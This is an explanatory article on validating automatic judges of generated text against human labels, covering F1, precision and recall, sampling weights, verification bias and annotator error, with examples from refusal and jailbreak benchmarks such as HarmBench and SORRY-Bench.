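# Validating a classifier as an automatic judge of generated text, and what its F1 score shows

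## What is an automatic judge of text, and how is it scored against people?

An automatic judge is a procedure that labels whether a piece of generated text has some property, such as being harmful or refusing a request. Researchers generate many outputs, usually with a language model, run the judge on each one, and report the share it labels as having the property. In safety tests, this share is often called the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that, according to the judge, drew a harmful answer from the model.

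People could do the labelling, and for a property such as harmfulness the researcher usually wants a human opinion, but there is too much text to label by hand. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, sent 631 prompts to each of 32 language models and had to sort more than 20,000 responses into refusals and answers. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, labelled all 4,233,923 examples in OpenOrca, a public collection of requests and answers for training chatbots; a person labelled 450 of them. Outside safety research, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, generated 8,000 stories and classified every sentence by how it treats physical space, while two annotators labelled 600 sentences by hand.

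In all of these projects, the published figure is the judge's count. The evidence that this count can be trusted comes from the validation sample, the small set of texts that both a person and the judge have labeled.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches for fixed phrases, such as "Sorry, I can't" and a dozen similar openings when counting refusals. This costs almost nothing, and anyone can rerun it. How well it works depends on how formulaic the texts are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus 90.0% of the time on responses to XSTest, a set of 450 test prompts. On OpenOrca, a much-reused list of thirteen refusal openings caught only 4.1% of the examples that a person had marked as failing to deliver what the request asked for. Most of these failures contain none of the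 listed phrases, and phrases like "I cannot" also appear in good answers. Part of the gap arises because Glass and Miron also count replies such as "the passage does not say", which the list's makers never meant to catch. Still, the result supports the general complaint in Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), that handwritten rules are fragile when the data change.

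A learned classifier gets its rules from a few thousand texts that people have labelled. A training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The model is usually a modest-sized language model that has already learned general patterns of language, and this further training is called fine-tuning. Rohrbacher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small model from 2018, for their five categories of narrative space. How well such a classifier works depends on how closely its training labels fit the property that the researcher wants to count. Glass and Miron tested three published refusal classifiers on their human-labelled examples, and the three caught between 0.4% and 17.0% of the failures. WildGuard, a safety classifier that labels whether a response answered the request, caught 94.1%.

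The remaining option is to prompt a general language model. The researcher writes the definition of the property into an instruction, attaches the text, and asks for a label. This needs no training data, and the researcher can change the definition by editing the instruction. However, the labels depend on the model and, to some extent, on the run. The *CompOrca* labels come from five passes over the whole corpus by LongCat-2.0, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download). Each pass flagged about 3% of the examples, but only 1.28% were flagged on all five, so more than half of the examples flagged on any single pass were not flagged on every pass. Changing the model affected the labels more. With the same instruction and a single pass each, LongCat-2.0 agreed with the human labels on 83.3% of the 450 examples, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed on 50.7%.

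Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, compared the three kinds on the same human labels. Their benchmark has 440 unsafe requests. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 model responses as fulfilling or refusing the request, and the team used 2,640 of these labels for training and 4,400 for testing. The table gives some of their results. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two labellers would reach by chance. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

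| Judge | Kind | Agreement with people (kappa, %) | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | fixed phrases | 37.3 | about 0 s |
| BERT, fine-tuned | learned classifier | 74.6 | about 4 s |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | learned classifier | 81.0 | about 11 s |
| WildGuard | learned classifier, trained elsewhere | 60.6 | about 13 s |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | general model | 53.9 | about 18 s |
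| GPT-4o, prompted | general model | 78.9 | about 260 s |

The fine-tuned Mistral model, with 7 billion parameters, slightly outscored GPT-4o in about a twenty-fourth of the time, on a single graphics processor. Xie and colleagues chose it because the study needed hundreds of passes. WildGuard did worse here than on OpenOrca because a classifier applies the definition it was trained on, and that definition fits some tasks better than others.

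The accuracy part of this comparison is out of date. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, and newer prompted judges do well without training. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a prompted judge matched the agreed human label on 95 of 100 responses when the question was whether the model had complied. The remaining arguments for a trained classifier are its lower cost and fixed version. Companies can replace the models behind commercial interfaces, which "can change under the hood without warning" (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *HarmBench*). A downloaded classifier stays the same, and other groups can run the identical judge on their own texts. Quan and colleagues did this when they used the fine-tuned Mistral judge from *SORRY-Bench* to count refusals two years later. An open-weight general model can also stay fixed, but LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and few groups can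 run it as easily as a model with 7 billion.

### The confusion matrix

To score a judge, researchers first decide to treat the human label as correct. This label is called the reference label, or gold label in Jurafsky and Martin, and some papers call the whole validation sample a golden set. Researchers then choose one of the two classes as the positive class, usually the one they want to count. In a safety test, the positives are the harmful answers, since "positive" does not imply approval.

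Each text in the sample falls into one of four groups. It is a true positive (TP) if both people and the judge label it positive, a false positive (FP) if only the judge does, a false negative (FN) if only people do, and a true negative (TN) if neither does. The table of these four counts is called the confusion matrix. All later examples use the following invented sample of 300 texts.

| | People: positive | People: negative | Total |
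|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: positive** | 80 (TP) | 20 (FP) | 100 |
| **Judge: negative** | 20 (FN) | 180 (TN) | 200 |
| **Total** | 100 | 200 | 300 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts, or simple combinations of such ratios.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
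| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 180 / 200 = 0.90 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 260 / 300 = 0.87 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70 |
| True rate (prevalence) | (TP + FN) / all texts | 100 / 300 = 33.3% |
| Reported rate | (TP + FP) / all texts | 100 / 300 = 33.3% |

Precision and recall are easy to confuse because both have TP in the numerator. Precision is the share of the judge's positives that people would also call positive, and recall is the share of people's positives that the judge found. Specificity is the share of people's negatives that the judge also called negative, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 0.10. There are two sets of terms because precision, recall and the F-measure come from information retrieval, the study of search, whereas the behavioural sciences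 commonly use sensitivity and specificity, as *Evaluation* (2020) recounts.

Accuracy is a poor summary of a classifier's performance when positives are rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. Glass and Miron had the same problem with real data. Labelling every example in OpenOrca as compliant would agree with 98.7% of their unanimous labels, so they left accuracy out of their comparison of methods.

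F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. A very cautious judge might have a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.20, meaning that it misses four in five positives. The ordinary average of the two is a respectable 0.60, while F1 is 0.33. When precision and recall are equal, as in the 300-text example, F1 equals both. The formula for F1 does not include TN. Youden's J does take TN into account, and is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

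### Three questions behind one score

Researchers use automatic judges in quite different ways, and a result such as "F1 = 0.80 against human labels" supports some of these uses better than others. Papers that report such a figure typically present it as general support for however they use the judge.

People who filter a training corpus need to know whether each text has the right label, because a wrong label removes a good example or keeps a bad one. In the 300-text example, a text that the judge marks positive has a 0.80 probability of being truly positive, and a text that it marks negative has a 0.90 probability (180/200) of being truly negative. The *CompOrca* labels suit filtering. The human annotator agreed with 130 of 150 sampled examples that all five passes had marked as failures, a precision of 86.7%.

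Others want the rate, which depends only on how many texts the judge labels positive. The judge in the running example makes 40 mistakes, but its rate is exactly right because its 20 false positives offset its 20 false negatives. If the false positives drop from 20 to 5 and nothing else changes, accuracy rises from 0.87 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.86, but the reported rate falls to 85/300, or 28.3%, five points below the true rate.

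Political scientists noticed this problem well before language models made it common. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, pointed out that computer scientists mostly optimise their methods to classify individual documents, while social scientists want the proportion of documents in each category. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warned that the usual shortcut, "classify-and-count", can give more biased proportions even as it classifies a larger share of documents correctly.

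A judge with a good F1 can still misstate the overall rate by several percentage points. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a prompted model relabelled 7,838 texts that already had human labels for hate speech, and reached an F1 of 0.865. It marked 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and missed 299 hateful ones, a surplus of 449 that puts the reported rate almost six points above the true rate. *CompOrca*, if anything, undercounts. Its strict flag covers 1.28% of the corpus, and Glass and Miron present the flagged examples as a subset of the failures and decline to estimate how many they missed. Their labels are good evidence about individual texts but a poor basis for estimating the total number of failures.

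The remaining use is comparison: does system A produce fewer harmful answers than system B? A judge can get both rates wrong and still answer this correctly. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from the identity

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

With the running example's recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.10, a system A with a true rate of 20% gets a reported rate of 24%, and a system B with a true rate of 30% gets 31%. Both reported rates are too high, but they still put the systems in the correct order. The gap between the systems shrinks from ten points to seven, a factor of 0.70, which is Youden's J.

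All of this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. If A's writing style doubles the judge's false positive rate to 0.20, A's reported rate rises to 32% and A looks worse than B. A single score pooled over both systems would not show this difference in error rates.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how far rankings can move in practice. It had five prompted models decide 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine systems, then compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. These judges picked the better of two answers, which is a different task from labelling one text at a time. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges each ordered about two differently from people, two more each differed on about six, and the fifth differed on about fifteen, not far from the 18 expected from a random ordering.

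The study of fictional worlds also rests on comparison. Its main finding is that machine-written stories dwell on atmosphere. The classifier labelled about 47% of the opening sentences in GPT-4.1's English stories as "perceived space", against about 19% in human fiction. On the 600 hand-labelled sentences, it was right 78.0% of the time, close to the 79.2% on which the two annotators agreed. The main finding, though, depends on whether the classifier makes similar errors on human and machine prose. Rohrbacher and colleagues had fine-tuned it on human fiction and drew the 600 sentences from machine-written stories, where it did about equally well on three of the four models and differently on Mistral 3.2. Uneven errors alone probably did not create a gap of 28 points, but a gap of three or four points would be much harder to believe with the same classifier and validation score.

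## How is the human-labelled sample built?

An F1 score measures a judge's errors on one set of texts that people chose and labelled under written rules. The same judge can score ten points higher or lower depending on how researchers chose the texts, and its score also tends to rise if they used the labels to improve the judge.

HarmBench is a good example because Mazeika and colleagues documented most of the steps in an appendix, and a later researcher scored the same judge on the same texts again. They released HarmBench in 2024 as a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, which they call behaviours, and used it to test 33 language models. Their main judge covers 300 of the behaviours, made up of 200 "standard" ones that stand alone and 100 "contextual" ones that refer to an accompanying passage.

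### Rules and texts

The team wrote eight criteria for labelling a response positive over several months, revising them when a response turned up that they did not cover. A response must be an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, so a harmful text about something else does not count. A response that does what was asked still counts if it includes a warning. Faulty code counts if it is clearly an attempt at the task, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness, not skill.

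Small changes in such rules shift the counts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a person checked a judge on 200 answers from a safety test, 100 from each of two models. The judge had a precision of 81.1% and a recall of 76.0% when pure gibberish did not count as a failure, and 77.0% and 80.2% when it did. F1 hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so a reader who saw only F1 could not have told that the definition had changed.

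Mazeika and colleagues report that they also put their criteria into the judge's prompt. The prompts on the Center for AI Safety's model card for the classifier are shorter than the annotators' list, with seven rules for contextual behaviours and four for standard ones. The four-rule prompt lacks the rules about warnings and failed attempts, so for two thirds of the behaviours the judge had less written guidance than the annotators.

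For human labelling, the team selected 600 responses from all their models and baseline attacks, "comprising one positive and one negative example as identified by our classifier". This probably means one flagged and one unflagged response for each of the 300 behaviours. The team must have used an early version of the classifier to pick them, since the final one did not exist yet. The annotators' majority label became the reference label. The appendix has only a placeholder where the agreement between annotators should be.

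### From labels to classifier

The team then adjusted prompts for GPT-4 until its answers agreed well with the majority labels on these 600 responses. GPT-4 was too expensive and too changeable to serve as the permanent judge, so they trained a smaller model to imitate it, a method called distillation. The smaller model was Llama 2 13B, which has open weights and 13 billion parameters.

In each of 15 rounds, the team sampled 10,000 to 15,000 new responses from a group of chat models and had GPT-4 label them. They compared GPT-4's labels with those of the current Llama classifier and added the disagreements to a pool of training examples. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 on the whole pool. The classifier's accuracy on the human-labelled set rose steadily over the rounds.

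The finished classifier agreed with the human majority on 93.19% of the set (94.53% on standard behaviours and 90.5% on contextual ones). The paper reports 41 errors, and the percentages fit a set of 602 responses, slightly more than the stated 600. The best older judge in the comparison, GPT-4 with a prompt from an earlier study, agreed with people on 88.37%.

The new classifier has an advantage in this comparison because its teacher's prompts were tuned on these same labels, whereas the competing GPT-4 used a prompt that another group wrote without them. Some of the five-point gap may therefore come from the tuning and might not appear on new responses.

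### Training, tuning and test labels

To avoid this problem, researchers split their labels into three groups. They use the training labels to set the model's parameters, and the tuning labels to choose between versions of the judge, such as those with different prompts or numbers of training rounds. They set the test labels aside until they have chosen a version, then use them to score it.

Machine learning researchers often call the tuning labels a "validation set", which is confusing because validating a finished judge requires test labels. HarmBench's validation set is a tuning set. GPT-4 supplied the training labels, but the team used the human labels to guide its choice of prompts and tracked the accuracy on them from round to round.

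A tuning set gives too high a score because some versions do well on it by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts that would each be right on 90% of texts in the long run, and scores them all on the same 600 labels. The measured accuracies will typically differ from 90% by about 1.2 points. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 92.3% on average, although it is no better than the others. The overestimate is smaller if the prompts make mostly the same mistakes, but it can be larger if the researcher reads the errors and rewrites the prompt to fix them.

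Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues measured the effect directly in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026). Their automatic judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a generated sentence reflected the facts supplied to the generator. The team labelled 540 sentences and used them to refine the judge's prompt, always running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Once the prompt was final, they labelled another 108 sentences and compared five judges on both samples. The table shows agreement with the human labels as a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

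| Judge | 540 tuning sentences | 108 later sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the judge that the team had used for tuning, got much worse. The later sample is small, but all five judges rated the same sentences and the other four changed by at most 0.05, so the new sentences were probably not just harder. Kochelka and colleagues suspect that the prompt was overfitted to quirks of DeepSeek's answers on the tuning sentences. They chose Kimi K3 as their main judge, partly because its agreement did not fall much on the later sample. Using test labels to make this choice can bias the test result, but choosing once among five candidates adds little bias.

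Many projects have no second sample for testing the judge. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, had people label 859 responses for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). It used these labels to compare candidate judges, find ambiguities in its labelling standard and select the final combination of models. It then reported error rates on human-labelled responses without describing a separate test set. The chosen combination passed 16.4% of the harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. It had the best balance of errors among the candidates, so its error rates on new responses may be slightly higher.

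A clean split is not hard to make when there are plenty of labels. Xie and colleagues set aside more than half of their *SORRY-Bench* labels for testing. Mazeika and colleagues divided their behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and forbade developers of attacks and defences to tune on the test part, but they did not split the human labels behind their judge in this way.

A further check used three sets of constructed responses whose correct labels were known in advance. One set contained harmless paragraphs, and another contained harmful answers to the wrong request. The classifier averaged 95.7% on these sets, which is good evidence against gross failures, but they are too artificial to show how much the tuning raised the 93.19% score.

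### The same classifier, measured again

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran the released classifier on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three annotators. Against the majority label, the classifier had a precision of 0.835, a recall of 0.974, an F1 of 0.899 and an accuracy of 0.901. The following table is calculated from these figures and the true-positive counts Gao gives for the other judges in the study.

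| | People: harmful | People: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: harmful** | 263 | 52 | 315 |
| **Judge: not harmful** | 7 | 274 | 281 |
| **Total** | 270 | 326 | 596 |

The accuracy implies about 59 errors, whereas the original paper reported 41 on a set of nearly the same size. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, which matched the benchmark's stored predictions on 98.7% of the items, all but about eight. Gao's paper does not discuss the discrepancy with the original count.

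The breakdown is more informative than the single agreement figure in the original paper because it shows which kind of error the classifier makes. Of the 59 errors, 52 were false alarms, so the classifier overstates the number of harmful answers on these texts. It labels 52.9% of them harmful, against 45.3% for the human majority. But the team tuned the classifier on these same texts, so the second measurement is not an independent test either.

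Gao also scored three small general models on the same texts with a short grading instruction. The best of them, Phi-3.5-mini, reached an F1 of 0.720, and the other two found fewer than one in five of the harmful responses. Gao did not tune the instruction and acknowledges that its wording may explain part of the low recall. As in the original paper, the comparison was between a judge built with the help of these labels and judges built without them.

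### When the judge's verdict decides which texts people label

The classifier flagged roughly half of the 596 responses, but this doesn't mean that the tested models gave harmful answers half the time, because the team apparently chose the responses by the classifier's labels. Choosing texts this way distorts every measure that mixes flagged and unflagged texts, though it avoids a sample made up mostly of negatives when positives are rare.

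Suppose a judge flags 1,000 texts in a pool of 10,000. Its precision is 0.80, so 800 of the flagged texts are true positives. It also misses 270 positives, which are 3% of the 9,000 unflagged texts. A researcher who does not know how many positives are in each group draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged texts at random and has people label them. On average, the sample will contain the following:

| | Sample of 400 | Texts in the pool per labelled text | Whole pool |
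|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| False positives | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| False negatives | 6 | 45 | 270 |
| True negatives | 194 | 45 | 8,730 |

Recall is 160/166, or 0.96, in the sample, but 800/1,070, or 0.75, in the pool. The sample underrepresents missed positives because they are all among the unflagged texts, and the researcher labelled only one in 45 unflagged texts, compared with one in five flagged texts.

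To correct for this, the researcher weights each labelled text by the number of pool texts it represents. Each flagged text in the sample represents 1,000/200 = 5 texts, and each unflagged one represents 9,000/200 = 45. Multiplying the sample counts by these weights gives the last column, which the researcher can use to calculate all the usual measures.

| Measure | Sample, unweighted | Reweighted to the pool |
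|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| True rate | 41.5% | 10.7% |

Precision stays the same after weighting, because its formula uses only flagged texts and the researcher drew those at random. Recall and F1 fall, while specificity and accuracy rise. The unweighted sample therefore overstates the first two and understates the last two, because it represents a pool in which the judge flags half the texts.

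Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the usual form, in which patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination. Leaving out the unexamined patients then makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling each group up to its full size, as in the table above, changes these to 57% and 91%. This correction assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy at random within each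 group, which is doubtful. When the sample consists of texts, random selection within each group is easy to arrange.

HarmBench's recall of 0.974 probably needs the same correction. In Gao's counts, people found 7 harmful responses among the 281 that the judge had passed, or 2.5%. If that rate and the precision of 0.835 held in a pool where the judge flagged 30% of responses, recall would be 0.93 and F1 0.88. If it flagged 10%, recall would be 0.79 and F1 0.81. These figures are rough because they treat the set as random draws from the flagged and passed responses, while the team apparently used an earlier classifier to draw one pair per behaviour. An exact correction would need the number of flagged and passed responses for every behaviour.

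### Choosing a sampling design

Researchers can estimate some measures directly from a validation sample, others only with weights, and some not at all, depending on whether they selected cases by the true label, by the classifier's label or at random. *Counting the Uncounted*, a 2026 study of police crash reports discussed below, makes this point about validation samples in general. The table applies it to the measures used here.

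| How researchers choose the texts | Valid without weights | What the other measures need |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | all measures | nothing |
| At random within strata, such as topics or ranges of the judge's score | measures within one stratum | the size of each stratum in the pool |
| At random within the judge's two verdicts | precision | the share of the pool that the judge flags |
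| From flagged texts only | precision | labels on unflagged texts |
| At random within the human labels, for example half harmful and half harmless | recall, specificity, Youden's J | the true rate in the pool |

Simple random sampling is the easiest design to defend. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, randomly sampled 1,584 test runs, half of those in its main evaluation, and had people review them without knowing which system had produced each run. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 87.88% to 90.66% of the runs, depending on the label. Because the sample was random, these percentages directly estimate agreement on the full set of runs.

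Few projects can review half of their data. In the pool of 10,000, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 43 positives for calculating recall and 40 flagged texts for calculating precision. Taking 200 flagged and 200 unflagged texts instead cuts the typical error in precision from about 0.06 to 0.03, but raises the typical error in recall slightly, from 0.07 to about 0.08. The recall estimate now depends on about six missed positives, each standing for 45 texts. If the sample had happened to include three missed positives, the weighted recall would have been 0.86, and with ten it would have been 0.64. The full title of the medical paper on verification bias describes corrections as inadequate "when there are few false negatives".

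If the judge gives each text a score, researchers can use it to choose which unflagged texts to label. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged texts score just below the threshold, and that these include 240 of the 270 missed positives. Splitting the 200 labels for unflagged texts evenly between these 1,000 texts and the other 8,000 lowers the typical error in recall from about 0.08 to about 0.05 without adding labels. The gain depends on most missed positives scoring close to the threshold, and a judge that makes confident mistakes may score many of them far below it.

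*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation comparing this design with random sampling for a classifier of company interviews. Both designs gave correct estimates on average. Drawing 60 texts from each of ten score ranges and weighting them reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, but the spread of the precision estimates fell only from 0.045 to 0.036.

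*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratifying by classifier score to estimate how much rule-breaking content a platform misses, and notes that people still decide every label. If the classifier's scores are uninformative, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as the researcher recombines the strata correctly.

Correct recombination means weighting the counts first and calculating the ratios afterwards. Overall accuracy is simply the average of the accuracies in the strata, weighted by the strata's shares of the pool. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of this estimate as

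variance = Σ (share of stratum)² × (variance within stratum),

so a large stratum with few labels can dominate the uncertainty. F1 is not an average of this kind. In the example with two verdict groups, F1 among the unflagged texts is zero, since there are no true positives there, and averaging it with the F1 of the flagged texts would give a meaningless number.

A text's weight is always one divided by its probability of entering the sample. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (2019) recommends this approach, called the Horvitz–Thompson method, for validation samples that are not random, because unweighted accuracy figures from them are typically biased. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) drew 500 samples from a population with known outcomes and found that weighted measures can reflect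 performance in the population more accurately than unweighted ones. Researchers can calculate the weights only if they recorded how many texts were in each stratum when they drew the sample.

Even correct weights extend the result only to texts that could have entered the sample. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It drew its validation sample from the reports that had passed a first filter, oversampled those where the model was unsure, and weighted the results to represent all the reports that had passed. The sample included none of the reports the filter had discarded, so the filter's recall had to be estimated separately.

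The same limit applies when people check only what a judge has flagged. In *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), reviewers inspected 100 pairs of photographs that an automatic search had flagged as showing the same person in training and test data. The researchers sampled from six bands of similarity, with extra pairs near the threshold, and weighted each band's precision by the number of flagged items in it. Multiplying the weighted precision by the flagged rate gives the share of the data that is a real overlap found by the search. This excludes overlaps that the search missed, which can't be estimated from those 100 pairs under any weighting.

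## How far can the human labels be trusted?

Every measure computed from the confusion matrix assumes that the human labels are correct. Reweighting a sample changes how much each label counts but doesn't correct wrong labels. Annotators tire, misread texts and interpret instructions differently, so researchers usually have several people label each text and combine their answers into one reference label.

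For yes-or-no labels, researchers usually take a majority vote among an odd number of annotators. Some projects use adjudication instead, in which the annotators discuss disputed texts or a senior colleague decides the label. For ratings on a scale, researchers take a mean or a median. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five people rate 1,361 model responses to forbidden requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, and used the median rating for each response as the reference.

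Averaging such ratings can reverse an annotator's real preference, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. Suppose an annotator rounds every private opinion up to a whole number. System X's stories are always worth 3.0, so they get a 3. System Y's stories alternate between 2.1 and 3.1, so they get ratings of 3 and 4. Y's stories are worth less on average (2.6 against 3.0), but their mean rating is higher (3.5 against 3). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected to find five preferences in an experiment with story generators, but averaged ratings recovered only two of them.

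Researchers also decide whose labels to keep. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, then left out one annotator whose agreement with the other five (0.49) was lower than their agreement with each other (0.56). Agreement figures alone can't show whether such an annotator was careless or was the only one who followed the instructions.

### Measuring agreement

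Raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label, can be high by chance when one label dominates. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people rating the fluency of machine-written summaries in SummEval, a widely used dataset, gave the top score of 5 in 88% of cases. Two people drawing their ratings at random from that distribution would agree about 78% of the time.

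Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each labeled the same share of texts positive as they actually did, but picked those texts at random. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 of 300 texts positive. By chance, both would label 1/3 × 1/3 of the texts positive and 2/3 × 2/3 negative, so they would agree on 5/9, or 0.556. If they actually agree on 260 texts, or 0.867, kappa is (0.867 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.70. The second row of the table has the same raw agreement but rarer positives.

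| Both positive | Only A | Only B | Both negative | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 180 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 250 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

In the second row, A and B each find 30 positives but share only 10 of them, which readers could not tell from a paper that reported only the 87%.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports that pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Even a high kappa shows only that people label consistently, because two annotators who follow the same bad instruction can agree and both be wrong.

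### What label errors do to F1

Suppose a judge is perfect, but 10% of the reference labels are flipped at random. The table shows how it scores on two samples of 300 texts.

| | 100 true positives in 300 | 30 true positives in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as TP | 90 | 27 |
| Counted as FP | 10 | 3 |
| Counted as FN | 20 | 27 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

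Most of the damage comes from negatives that the annotators wrongly marked positive. The judge is right to pass them, but each one counts as a miss. In the second sample there are 27 of these, as many as the correctly labelled positives. With a true rate r and a share e of flipped labels, the perfect judge's score is

F1 = 2r(1 − e) / (2r(1 − e) + e).

If only 1% of the texts are positive, a 10% error rate in the labels lowers the F1 score to 0.15, although accuracy is still 0.90.

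A majority vote helps a lot if the annotators' mistakes are independent. If three people each mislabel 10% of texts, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same text, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With those labels, the perfect judge would score 0.96 on the first sample and 0.87 on the second.

The gain disappears if all three annotators misread the same texts, since the majority is then wrong on 10% of texts, as often as each annotator. In an intermediate case, all three misread the same 5% of texts, and each also errs independently on 5% of the rest. The majority is then wrong on 5.7% of texts, and adding more annotators cannot bring this below 5%.

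Researchers can seldom measure how often annotators err, because there is usually nothing better to compare them with. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by asking people whether a person or a machine had written a text, a question with a known answer. They recruited 780 people online, who each read five stories, news articles or recipes. People were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, a model from 2020. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa that also works for larger groups, was close to 0. Short training with instructions or examples raised accuracy to 55% at most. Taking a majority vote can't make labels like these reliable, because the annotators are guessing.

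Harmfulness is easier to see in a text than authorship is, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate how accurate safety labels are. The reasons annotators gave for their judgments are probably more relevant. Clark and colleagues found that 47% of these reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% content. An annotator who focuses on form could easily mark a fluent but empty answer as harmful.

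### When the judge makes the annotators' mistakes

Label errors make a good judge look worse if they are random, and better if the judge shares them with the annotators. In the running example, the judge has 20 false positives and 20 false negatives. Suppose the annotators mislabelled 30 of the 300 texts (10 positives and 20 negatives).

| Judge | F1 against correct labels | F1 if the label errors are unrelated to the judge's | F1 if the judge repeats all 30 label errors |
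|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 0.86 | not possible |
| Running example | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The worse judge can therefore beat the perfect one, 0.95 to 0.86. Nothing in the two scores would reveal the reversal.

Annotators who see a model's answer before giving their own can end up sharing its mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. On some categories, the same model's F1 was up to 0.56 higher against these labels than against labels people had made without help. Many companies have people review a model's labels in this way, which makes the approved labels a poor test of that model.

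In fraud detection, investigators correct some of the labels before scoring a classifier. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) proves that the error in the estimated false positive rate depends on how the remaining label mistakes correlate with the classifier's scores. Cleaning methods that leave a strong correlation can make the false positive rate look far too low, even if the cleaned labels contain the right number of positives.

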